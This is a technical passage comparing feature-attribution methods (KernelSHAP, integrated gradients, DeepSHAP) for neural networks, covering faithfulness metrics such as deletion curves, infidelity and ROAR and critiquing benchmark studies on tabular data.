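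A comparison can easily mix output scales by accident. KernelSHAP explains whatever number the user's function returns, often a probability, while users of integrated gradients often choose the logit. A fair comparison gives every method the same output scale and the same reference inputs. For integrated gradients, using the same reference inputs means averaging attributions over the background set that KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP use.

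Adding up each method's attributions is a quick way to check whether the methods have explained the same quantity. If the sums differ by more than the numerical error, they have not. Equal sums don't prove that the methods used the same baseline, as the three zero-output baselines show, so a study also has to report its reference inputs.

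## How faithfulness is measured

Methods can disagree even when they explain the same output with the same reference inputs, and researchers often use a faithfulness score to choose between them. To compute one, they usually change some input features, rerun the model and check whether the output changes as the attributions imply.

Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, offers nine faithfulness scores (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*). *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides ten common scores into those that use only the ranking of the features and those that use the attribution values.

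### Deletion and insertion curves

A *deletion test* checks whether removing the highest-ranked features lowers the output quickly. The software sorts the features by attribution and replaces the top one with a reference value, such as zero or the feature's mean. It runs the model, replaces the next feature as well, and continues until it has replaced every feature. An *insertion test* checks whether the top features are enough to produce the output. It starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order.

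The usual summary is the area under each curve. Let d₀ be the original output and d_k the output after k of K replacements. *LAYER* (2025), which explains predictions of low back pain by layers of tissue, computes

$$\text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{d_{k-1}+d_k}{2}$$

and uses the same formula for insertion. A low deletion area and a high insertion area count as faithful. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

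Two scores from language processing are based on the same checks, applied at a single point. Let R be the set of features named in an explanation. *Comprehensiveness* is how much removing R lowers the output, and high values are good. *Sufficiency* is how much keeping only R lowers the output, and low values are good.

These two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an applicant's risk score rises by 1 if they have a bankruptcy, a late payment or both, and by 0.2 if they use credit heavily. An applicant with all three has a score of 1.2.

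| Reason named | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| Heavy use of credit | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |

Bankruptcy is the better reason by sufficiency because it accounts for most of the score on its own, but it is the worse reason by comprehensiveness because the late payment would keep the score just as high if the bankruptcy were removed.

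### Scores that use the attribution values

*Faithfulness correlation* measures whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the output. The software draws random subsets S of a fixed size, replaces the features in each subset, and records the fall in the output. The score is the correlation between these falls and the summed attributions:

$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; F(x)-F(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

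Here x with the subscript ∖S is the input after the replacement. The score runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying all the attributions by ten wouldn't change it, so it can't show whether they have the right size.

*Infidelity* does measure size. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared error when one uses the attributions to predict changes in the output:

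$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i a_i I_i - \bigl[F(x)-F(x-I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

I is the amount subtracted from each feature, drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. A lower score on the formula is better. The numbers aᵢ are rates per unit of the feature, so an attribution from any of the three methods has to be divided by the feature's distance from the baseline before it goes into the formula. In the two-feature example, integrated gradients gives x1 an attribution of 8/3 over a distance of 4, so the rate is 2/3.

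### A score for the two-feature example

For F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (4, 1) with baseline (0, 0), setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 2, and setting x2 to 0 raises it by 1. Attributions that exactly matched the decrease in output would be 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

KernelSHAP's attributions are 2.5 and −0.5, so each is off by 0.5 and the squared errors sum to 0.50. The table also shows the effect of moving each feature only halfway to the baseline. Moving x1 from 4 to 2 lowers the output by 2, and moving x2 from 1 to 0.5 raises it by 0.5. The predicted change for a halfway move is half the attribution.

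| Method | Attributions | Error, full replacement | Error, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3, −2/3 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| DeepSHAP, second network | 3, −1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

KernelSHAP has the lowest error with full replacement and the highest with halfway replacement. The model and the attributions are the same in both columns, so the order changes only because the software moves the features by a different amount.

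KernelSHAP was certain to have the lowest error under full replacement because, with two features, its regression minimises this same sum of squared errors, subject to the attributions adding up to 2. Without that constraint, the best attributions would be 2 and −1, which have no error but violate completeness because they sum to 1.

Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar explanations minimise infidelity for some choice of changes:

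| Changes to the input | Attributions with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features go to the baseline together | Any that satisfy completeness |
| One feature at a time goes to the baseline | The effect of removing each feature alone |
| Random subsets go to the baseline, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |
| One feature at a time moves by a tiny amount | The gradient |

The result for Shapley values requires an infinite weight on removing all the features, as in KernelSHAP's regression. A finding that KernelSHAP has the lowest infidelity may therefore show only that the test changed the inputs in much the same way as the regression does.

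Faithfulness correlation can be circular in the same way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied a bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to list in a credit refusal notice. The procedure picks the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values. They constructed a version of faithfulness correlation with KernelSHAP's weights and proved that it ranks all notices of a given length exactly as the bank's procedure does. An auditor who used this score to check the procedure would therefore always approve its choice.

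A deletion curve avoids this circularity but can't distinguish the three methods here, because they all rank x1 first. Deleting x1 takes the output from 2 to 0, where it stays, so the deletion area is 0.5 for all three. The insertion area is 2 for all three. Attributions of 100 and −98 would get the same areas, because they also rank x1 first.

Faithfulness correlation also has few data points here. Removing one feature at a time gives only two, and all three methods get a perfect 1. If the software also removes both features together, the correlations are 0.988 for KernelSHAP, 0.982 for integrated gradients and 0.971 for DeepSHAP. Real data have more features, so rankings can differ in more ways, but methods that rank the features in the same order will still get identical curves.

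### Inputs unlike the training data

One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how much the network's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues worried that the altered images might look unlike anything in the training data, so the score could fall because the network performs badly on unfamiliar images, not because those pixels mattered. They thought this was less of a concern for linear and logistic models, which are too simple to behave strangely on such images.

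One remedy is conditional replacement, which fills in realistic values, but it changes what the test measures. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model returns x1, and x2 always equals x1. If the software removes x1 and infers its value from x2, it restores the same number, so the output doesn't change. An explanation that correctly gives all the credit to x1 would then look unfaithful.

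A different remedy is *ROAR* (remove and retrain), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. It has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every example in the dataset and sort each example's features.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top features in every example with an uninformative value.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered data, five for each method and each share removed.
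4. Compare their accuracy with the original accuracy. A larger drop counts in favour of the attribution method.

The new networks were trained on altered inputs, so unfamiliar inputs alone no longer explain a drop in accuracy. In a test on artificial data with the informative features ranked last, accuracy held steady until 75 percent of the features had been removed and the removal reached the informative ones. Retraining takes a lot of computation, since comparing three methods at five levels of removal requires 75 training runs.

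ROAR also tests a series of retrained models instead of the model that needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that its result therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the example with two equal features, the original model uses only x1. Without x1, a retrained model can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets a poor score. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all copies of a feature are gone. A lender has to explain the model that refused the applicant, and a new model trained on other data can't show whether the explanation was right.

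Retraining can introduce new clues too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra information. For instance, if a method always marks an object's outline, the missing pixels will trace that outline.

ROAR is hard to interpret, as an early result for DeepSHAP and integrated gradients shows. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With both methods, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. The methods that scored best produced smooth maps, and another method did as well as they did once its map was smoothed. The attributions of DeepSHAP and integrated gradients may have been poor, or they may have been scattered, leaving enough pixels in every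 part of the image for a new network to learn from.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) has since found that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions. It found the same bias in *ROAD* (remove and debias), a faster test that fills the removed pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and keeps the original network. The 70 percent figure is therefore weak evidence against DeepSHAP and integrated gradients, and it is not evidence about their performance on tables, which have no neighbouring pixels to smooth over.

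### Replacement values that match a baseline

The replacement value in the test can coincide with the baseline of one of the methods. Suppose an analyst runs integrated gradients on the two-feature example with two baselines and scores both results by the summed squared error from before:

| Baseline | Attributions | Error, replacing with (0, 0) | Error, replacing with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8/3, −2/3 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
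| (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each baseline wins the test that uses it as the replacement. The same confound affected the mortality experiment with older men described earlier.

A deletion test can also miss a method's errors when it replaces pixels with the method's baseline value. With a black baseline, for example, the method gives black pixels zero attribution even if they matter to the prediction. Turning those pixels black doesn't alter them, so the output stays the same and the zero attribution looks correct.

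*Back to the Baseline* (2025), which studies these effects in deletion and insertion tests, cites an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value. Besides giving all the methods the same reference inputs, an analyst can repeat the test with several replacement values. If the same method scores best every time, the result doesn't depend on one replacement value happening to match that method's reference input. If the best method changes, the ranking depends on the replacement value, but repeating the test can't show which value is right, because that depends on what the user wants to compare the input with.

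### Attributions known in advance

Some researchers avoid replacements by building a case where they know the answer. They write down a model or a process that generates data, work out the correct attributions φ*, and measure how far a method's attributions are from them, for example with the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\phi^*_i)^2$$

*XAI-Units* (2025) collects such cases as unit tests, which in programming are small checks of individual parts of the software. For images, researchers often paste relevant and irrelevant parts together and see where the attributions fall. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found comparatively few such tests on tabular data for methods that use a network's internals.

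These tests are good at exposing outright errors, such as credit for a feature that the model ignores. But a network may not learn the rule that generated its data. If it relies on a proxy for the true cause instead, attributions that match the rule are wrong about the network. Writing the model by hand avoids this problem, but the tests then use models that nobody would deploy.

Even with a handwritten model, the correct attributions can depend on the definition chosen. In the two-feature example, they are (2.5, −0.5) under Shapley values and (8/3, −2/3) under proportional sharing along the straight path. When a model only adds up separate effects, the correct answer is undisputed, and integrated gradients and the exact Shapley value both give it. Testing on such a model can reveal errors from using too few steps or too small a sample, but it can't show which of the two methods treats interactions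 better.

### Other properties of an explanation

Benchmarks often report faithfulness next to other scores that measure something else. Each of these has a trivial way to get a perfect or near-perfect result:

| Property | What the score measures | A useless explanation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How little the attributions change when the input changes slightly | The same numbers for every input |
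| Randomisation | How much the attributions change when someone scrambles the network's parameters | New random numbers each time |
| Complexity | How few features receive most of the credit | All the credit to one arbitrary feature |
| Localisation | How much of the credit falls where experts expect it | The experts' own region, without running the model |

A common robustness score is *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in the attributions over all inputs y within a distance r of x:

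$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation is optimal by this measure. Low sensitivity isn't always desirable, because if the model's behaviour changes sharply near the input, a faithful explanation should change too.

A randomisation check replaces the network's parameters with random or noisy ones and computes the correlation between the attributions before and after the change. A high correlation suggests that the method mostly reproduces the input. A low correlation shows that the attributions depend on the network, but they may still describe it incorrectly.

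Agreement with experts measures plausibility. One such measure, the localisation score, is the share of the attributions that falls inside a box drawn around the object in a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings can also influence a prediction. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf it sat on. If the network used the leaf, an explanation confined to the box would be more plausible but less faithful. A doctor who sees attributions in an unexpected place may have found a bad explanation or a bad model, and can't tell which from the localisation score.

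### Calibration against a random explanation

A raw score is hard to judge. If removing the top-ranked 20 percent of pixels halves the output, the ranking may be excellent, or the network may be so fragile that removing any 20 percent would do the same.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, address this with an idea from weather forecasting, where a forecast has skill only if it beats a simple reference. They trained two networks to recognise the decade of a map of yearly average temperatures and explained the predictions with several methods, including integrated gradients and DeepSHAP. They also made up an explanation from uniform random numbers. If q is a method's score and q_r the score of the random explanation, the *skill score* is

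$$1-\frac{q}{q_r}\ \text{ if a perfect score is 0},\qquad \frac{q-q_r}{1-q_r}\ \text{ if a perfect score is 1}$$

A skill of 0 means the method is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. If a method has a faithfulness correlation of 0.6 and random numbers have 0.1, its skill is (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.56.

In both networks, integrated gradients scored well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity. It scored lower on the randomisation check, probably because it multiplies by each feature's distance from the baseline, which scrambling the network does not change. The plain gradient and its noise-averaged variants were about as robust and did better on the randomisation check, but they were less faithful. Scores on other properties, such as localisation, varied with the network's architecture.

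Bommer and colleagues gave integrated gradients and DeepSHAP the same references, 100 maps of zeros, which amount to a single baseline. Because the data were standardised, that baseline is the average temperature at every location. Sharing it makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but the comparison does not show how either would perform with real maps as references.

The random reference also partly corrects for strange inputs, since random removal produces them too. The correction is incomplete because scattered holes and one large hole can disturb a network differently.

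A skill score reaches 1 only if the deletion area is 0, which may be impossible. In the two-feature example, the deletion area is 0.5 if x1 is deleted first and 2 if x2 is deleted first, so a random order averages 1.25. All three methods have a skill of 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.6. This is the highest skill possible in the example, but a reader could easily mistake it for a mediocre result. Reporting the best achievable score along with the random one would prevent this, though finding the best score for many features can take too many model runs.

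### Whether the scores agree with one another

Sarpong and Commey summarise an early study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that several popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with each other. The method that ranked first on one score often ranked last on another.

In more recent work, only some faithfulness scores agree with each other. *DocXEval* (2026) correlated the rankings from different scores across datasets, explanation methods and models that process documents. Faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and three other scores based on removing features agreed strongly. Infidelity did not agree with any other faithfulness score, nor did *monotonicity*, which checks whether the output keeps rising as features are added back in order of importance.

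Guo and colleagues claim to prove that one explanation can be optimal on all ten of their scores, which would make the disagreement harmless. But their proof assumes that a single set of attributions gives the best correlation for every collection of feature subsets. Interactions can make this impossible. Suppose removing x1 matters more than removing x2 while x3 is present, but less once x3 is gone. Adding x3's attribution to those of x1 and x2 doesn't change which is larger, so the attributions get one of the two comparisons wrong. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking of another. In their view, the scores test different claims about the model, so a user has to decide which one the explanation is supposed to make.

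Faithfulness scores can agree and still be wrong if they share a fault. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) therefore proposed measuring a score's *diagnosticity*, the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. This requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, made such pairs by damaging explanations. They turned each explanation into curves, each showing one feature's effect at each of its values. Then they either added noise to the curves or shuffled each feature's effects among its values. The table shows how often each score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, averaged over 13 datasets. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

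| Score | Mild noise | Shuffled effects | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

Sparseness and complexity both measure how concentrated the attributions are. They usually ranked the damaged explanation higher, because noise tends to inflate the attributions of a few features. A benchmark that includes these metrics in a total score can therefore give bad explanations a higher score.

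Infidelity's failure on shuffled effects is more surprising. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling preserves the sizes of the attributions, and that infidelity mostly tests size. Their settings may also have contributed, since they changed each feature by only about a fifth of its standard deviation. Such small changes test the model's slope near the input, but attributions relative to a distant baseline don't describe that slope. Together, this result and *DocXEval* give reason to distrust a ranking based on infidelity alone, but they don't prove that infidelity fails when the changes reach the baseline.

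Max-sensitivity performed well even though it does not compare the attributions with the model's output. It detected the damage because noisy curves are jagged, and a smooth but wrong explanation would have scored well. Faithfulness correlation performed best in this test, but telling an intact explanation from a badly damaged one is much easier than telling KernelSHAP from integrated gradients when both have run correctly.

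Sarpong and Commey advise using several diverse scores and reporting where they disagree. The scores that agreed in *DocXEval* all involve removing or replacing features, so an unsuitable replacement value could distort all of them at once. A test with known attributions, or the same scores repeated with other replacement values, would be more informative than another deletion score.

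## What comparisons on tabular data have found

The three methods should be easiest to compare on tables with few columns, where exact Shapley values are feasible to compute. However, recent studies usually cover only two of the three or run DeepLIFT instead of DeepSHAP, and several come from researchers testing a method of their own.

### Networks written by hand

*XAI-Units* pairs synthetic tables with neural networks that have hand-set parameters, so that each network has one known behaviour. One network adds up weighted features. In another, some features cancel the effect of others. A third changes the weight of a numerical feature, such as salary, depending on a category, such as old or young. Most of the tables have ten features, and the developers scored each method on 1,000 rows.

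They derived the correct attributions by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and measured each method's mean squared error against them. They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers on the same data, and ran five trials. Each cell in the table gives the error on the handcrafted network first, then the error on the trained one. Shapley sampling is the older estimator that Lundberg and Lee compared with KernelSHAP in 2017.

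| Test | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 / 0.003 | 0 / 0.003 | 0 / 0.002 | 0 / 0.001 |
| Cancelling features | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| Number and category | 0 / 0.084 | 0 / 0.089 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| Meaningful zeros | 0 / 0.345 | 0 / 0.351 | 0 / 0.301 | 0 / 0.218 |
| Logical AND | 0 / 0.044 | 0 / 0.045 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
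| Logical OR | 0 / 0.034 | 0 / 0.033 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.010 / 0.034 |

KernelSHAP has the largest error in four of the six tests, most likely because it ran with too few coalitions. *XAI-Units* attributes the error to KernelSHAP's linear regression, which can't fit a strongly non-linear network. That explanation is incomplete, because with all coalitions the regression gives exact Shapley values for any model, and ten features have only 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Shapley sampling estimates the same values, yet its error on the handcrafted cancellation network was about an eighth of KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP's good result on the weighted sum is also consistent with too few coalitions, since an additive model needs only enough of them to determine the coefficients.

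Shapley sampling therefore gives a better comparison between Shapley values and integrated gradients. On the trained networks, it performs almost the same as integrated gradients for cancelling features, AND and OR, and slightly better for the number and category.

The methods differ more on the handcrafted cancellation network. A smaller network, ReLU(x − 10c), in which c cancels x, shows how this can happen when the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Along the straight path from baseline to input, the value inside the ReLU is negative from the start, so the slopes are zero and integrated gradients gives both features 0. DeepLIFT also gives both features 0, because the ReLU's output is the same at both ends. The Shapley values are 1/2 for x and −1/2 for c, because x raises the output when c is absent. Integrated gradients had a smaller error on the trained networks. The developers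 suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes are zero at the same time.

A method's score also depends on how the comparison defines the correct attribution. Suppose a model multiplies salary by 1 for young applicants and by 3 for old ones. For an old applicant with a salary of 1, compared with a young baseline applicant with a salary of 0, the Shapley values are 2 for salary and 1 for age. Resetting salary alone to its baseline lowers the output by 3, and resetting age alone lowers it by 2. If the correct attribution is defined as the effect of resetting one input, even exact Shapley values are counted as wrong here.

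The errors of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients differ by at most 0.006 in the table. DeepSHAP with a single baseline is the same as DeepLIFT, so this suggests that DeepSHAP and integrated gradients perform alike on small networks when they share a baseline. Similar average errors don't prove that the two methods gave each row the same attributions, though.

A seventh test exposed a fault in the Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT. Some features added the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so those features should get zero attribution. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP had no error on the handcrafted network, while DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Captum had applied one of DeepLIFT's normalisation steps to the probabilities, although the method's inventors intended it for the scores. Applying it to the scores reduced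 the error to zero.

### Networks that have to learn a rule

Older benchmarks derived the correct attributions from the data. XAI-Bench, from 2021, generates tables from common statistical distributions and calculates the attributions from those distributions. OpenXAI, from 2022, draws clusters of points from normal distributions, and its reference attributions are correct for the most accurate possible model. OpenXAI also runs attribution methods on real datasets, where the correct attributions are unknown. A trained network may not follow the rule behind its data, and *XAI-Units* avoids this problem by using handcrafted networks.

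A test by Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, returns to trained networks, and it compares DeepSHAP itself with integrated gradients. Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, generated tables with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score, and the class with the highest score, after some random noise, becomes the label. There were three tasks:

- **Linear:** each score is a weighted sum of the same five features.
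- **Sparse:** the scores are non-linear functions of a few features, such as sin(x0) + x1².
- **Interaction:** the scores contain products, such as x0·x1 + x2.

The other 14 or 15 features are noise. For each task, Katakam trained networks with four hidden layers on four separately generated tables. The scores use the absolute values of the attributions and include only rows that the network classified correctly. The last column shows Katakam's own method, which multiplies the slopes at the input by a matrix of typical slopes from the training data, and so suppresses unusual ones.

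| Task and score | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | Katakam's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: rank correlation | 0.642 | 0.559 | 0.707 |
| Linear: credit given to noise | 16% | 25% | 7% |
| Sparse: rank correlation | 0.511 | 0.403 | 0.516 |
| Sparse: credit given to noise | 41% | 45% | 24% |
| Interaction: rank correlation | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.534 |
| Interaction: credit given to noise | 50% | 53% | 40% |

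In Katakam's comparison, DeepSHAP did better than integrated gradients on every line. But DeepSHAP used 200 training rows as its background set, while integrated gradients used only the training mean as its baseline. Katakam did not average integrated gradients over the same 200 rows, so DeepSHAP's advantage could come from the difference in baselines. Erion and colleagues had already found a small gain from averaging integrated gradients in this way.

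The rank correlations are better than they look because ties limit how high they can go. On the linear task, 15 of the 20 features tie for last place with a correct attribution of zero. A method that gives them slightly different nonzero numbers can reach a correlation of at most 0.76, even if it ranks the other five perfectly. On the sparse task, only two or three features affect the winning class's score. If the correct attributions refer to that score, as they do on the linear task, the limit is 0.52 or 0.62, depending on the class. DeepSHAP's 0.511 is therefore close to the best possible result, and the gap to integrated gradients is larger than it appears.

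On the two non-linear tasks, Katakam defined the correct attribution for each feature as its value times the slope of the true score at the input. This definition counts the product of two features in full for each of them. For example, if the score is x0·x1 + x2 and the input is (2, 1, 1.5), the correct attributions are 2, 2 and 1.5, so x2 ranks last. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and integrated gradients both split the product evenly and give 1, 1 and 1.5, so x2 ranks first. A method can therefore be marked down for splitting the product even if it describes the model perfectly.

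The definition alone did not determine the scores, because multiplying the inputs by the trained network's own slopes scored no better than integrated gradients on those two tasks. Part of the error must come from differences between the network and the rule. The networks classified all their training rows correctly, including those mislabelled by the random noise, but only about 85 percent of new rows on the two non-linear tasks, so they had evidently memorised some noise. Credit for a noise feature may therefore describe the network correctly, in which case a method that suppresses it would hide a real fault from a developer.

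Even on the linear task, the benchmark's correct attributions describe the labeling rule better than they describe the trained network. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 in all three class scores could never change which class wins. Training would give the network no reason to use that feature, but the correct attributions would still give it credit.

DeepSHAP took about 33 milliseconds per row and integrated gradients about 2. DeepSHAP needs one pass per reference and used 200 references, while integrated gradients used 50 steps from one baseline, so DeepSHAP needed four times as many passes for each class. The SHAP library may also have computed attributions for all three classes before Katakam kept those of the predicted class, which would explain most of the remaining difference.

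### Retraining on census and credit data

Katakam also compared the methods with ROAR, the test that removes the highest-ranked features and retrains the model. He used the Adult Income dataset, which has 45,222 census records and 104 features after encoding, and the Credit Card Default dataset, which has 30,000 customers and 23 features. He averaged the size of each feature's attributions over the training rows to get one ranking for the whole dataset, then replaced the top 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of features with their means.

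Katakam reports the area under the accuracy curve, which converts to the average accuracies in this table. A lower number counts as better.

| Dataset | Accuracy before removal | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 81.5% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Credit Card Default | 77.4% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

Integrated gradients did slightly better than DeepSHAP on the Adult Income census data and slightly worse on the credit data. All five methods tested were within 1.8 percentage points of one another on each dataset, and Katakam concludes that none dominates. His own method, which ranked first on most of the scores for synthetic data, came last on Adult Income.

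The methods' scores could differ only a little on this test. About 78 percent of the customers in the credit dataset did not default, so a model that always predicted repayment would be slightly more accurate than the original network. On Adult Income, removing the top 5 to 10 percent of features, as ranked by any method except LIME, raised accuracy to about 82 percent. Katakam suggests that the retrained networks switched to correlated features.

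The comparison also did not include a random ranking of features. Without one, five similar results can mean either that all the methods found the important features or that removing any features would have had much the same effect. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* had included a random ranking in its tests on images, where integrated gradients did no better than random.

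### Average ranks on health and sales data

Guo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP on two small tabular tasks. They tested DeepSHAP only on images. One network predicts a person's age group from health survey data on 2,278 people. The other predicts the sales channel of a wholesaler's 440 customers from their spending on different products. The table shows each method's rank among nine methods, averaged over ten faithfulness scores.

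| Method | Age group | Sales channel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 3.9 | 8.9 |

DeepFaith is Guo and colleagues' own method, a network that learns to produce explanations. They trained it on other methods' explanations that had passed a filter based on the same ten scores. They also trained it to maximise the correlation between summed attributions and changes in the output, which several of the scores measure. DeepFaith's first place shows that this training works, but is weak evidence that its explanations are better in other respects.

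KernelSHAP's last place on the sales data is easier to explain. Guo and colleagues gave it ten samples per prediction. The model has seven features, so evaluating 126 coalitions would have given the exact Shapley values for a single baseline. Integrated gradients had 20 steps, at the low end of the range its inventors recommend.

The age-group ranks reflect tiny differences between methods. The eight existing methods got identical results on four of the ten scores, including the deletion test, and their faithfulness correlations all lay between −0.171 and −0.180, slightly worse than the average of zero expected from random numbers. Guo and colleagues blame a mismatch between complex methods and a simple model. Another possible cause is their format for explanations, which allows only numbers from 0 to 1, although attributions can be negative. If the conversion discards the sign, a feature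 that lowers the output appears to raise it.

The methods differed clearly on only one score, a correlation between attributions and the variation in the output. KernelSHAP got 0.53, integrated gradients 0.08 and DeepLIFT −0.03. KernelSHAP's average rank was still worse than that of integrated gradients, because a lead of 0.45 on one score counts the same in the ranking as a lead of 0.001 on another.

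In running time, KernelSHAP was by far the slowest of the three despite its ten samples:

| Method | Age group | Sales channel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 ms | 0.19 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 2.84 ms | 0.22 ms |
| KernelSHAP | 37.6 ms | 49.4 ms |

Ten model evaluations need less arithmetic than 20 gradients, so KernelSHAP must have spent most of its time on drawing samples, fitting the regression and other overhead. For a network this small, the number of model evaluations is a poor guide to running time.

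Pereira and colleagues covered many more datasets in 2026, explaining several types of model on 32 classification tables with 748 to 76,000 rows and 4 to 1,776 features. They compared KernelSHAP, their version of SHAP, with LIME and with removing one feature at a time. They left out integrated gradients and DeepSHAP because they wanted methods that work on any model.

Their study therefore can't rank the three methods, but it does affect how far to trust the other results. They separated the rows that every model classified correctly from those that every model got wrong, and found that good predictions did not always come with good explanations. The complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features seemed to matter more. If so, a ranking from two datasets, such as Guo and colleagues' or the ROAR results, may not hold on a third.

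### DeepSHAP against KernelSHAP in 2021

The direct comparison of these two methods on tables is older. In 2021, DeepSHAP's developers, Chen and colleagues, tested their extended version of it on chains of models built from health, image and financial data. In the image chain, a neural network turns pictures into features for a second model.

DeepSHAP's explanations reportedly did as well in deletion tests as those of methods that work on any model, including KernelSHAP, and were about ten times faster to compute. This speedup is much smaller than the factor of several hundred estimated by counting operations for a single network, but the two figures are for different models and settings.

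The health test shows why the result may not carry over to an ordinary neural network. Chen and colleagues explained the loss of a model that predicts mortality using a collection of decision trees. The extended version used a separate algorithm to compute Shapley values for the trees and applied the Rescale rule only to the last step, from the prediction to the loss, so errors could not build up over many layers as they do in a network.

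The model in the same experiment was trained on survey data up to 2008 and did much worse on data from 2009 to 2014. Attributing the loss to the input features suggested that blood lead levels were part of the reason. Chen and colleagues checked this by removing blood lead for the ten people whose loss it affected most in each period. The removal had a larger effect in the later data, which confirmed what the attributions had suggested.

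Other researchers have since compared KernelSHAP with DeepLIFT, for example in *XAI-Units* and in tests by Guo and colleagues. Both comparisons used a single reference and probably too few coalitions, so they don't show whether DeepSHAP matches KernelSHAP on a trained network with a background set.

### How much the methods disagree

Two methods can have similar scores and still attribute the same applicant's prediction to different features. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem, and measured it by how much two methods agree on the top features and their order. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct attributions, so it is easy to do on real data. But two methods can agree because they make the same mistake, as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did on the handcrafted cancellation network.

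In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested DeepSHAP and integrated gradients on an unusual table, whose columns are features extracted from the language model GPT-2 Small. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a small classifier on 116 of these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and explained its output with both methods.

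The DeepSHAP and integrated gradients rankings of the 116 features had a correlation of 0.617. DeepSHAP used 100 training rows as baselines, while integrated gradients used the mean of those rows. The classifier has one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output, so the two methods would have agreed exactly if they had shared a baseline. Apart from numerical error, the different baselines must therefore explain all of the disagreement.

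Xie and Al-Moubayed then increased each feature inside the language model and measured the change in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The correlation between the size of the attributions and the size of these changes was 0.279 for DeepSHAP and 0.278 for integrated gradients. Neither method predicted the direction of the change. When they altered the feature at every word instead of only the last one, the correlations fell to 0.210 and 0.152, neither statistically significant.

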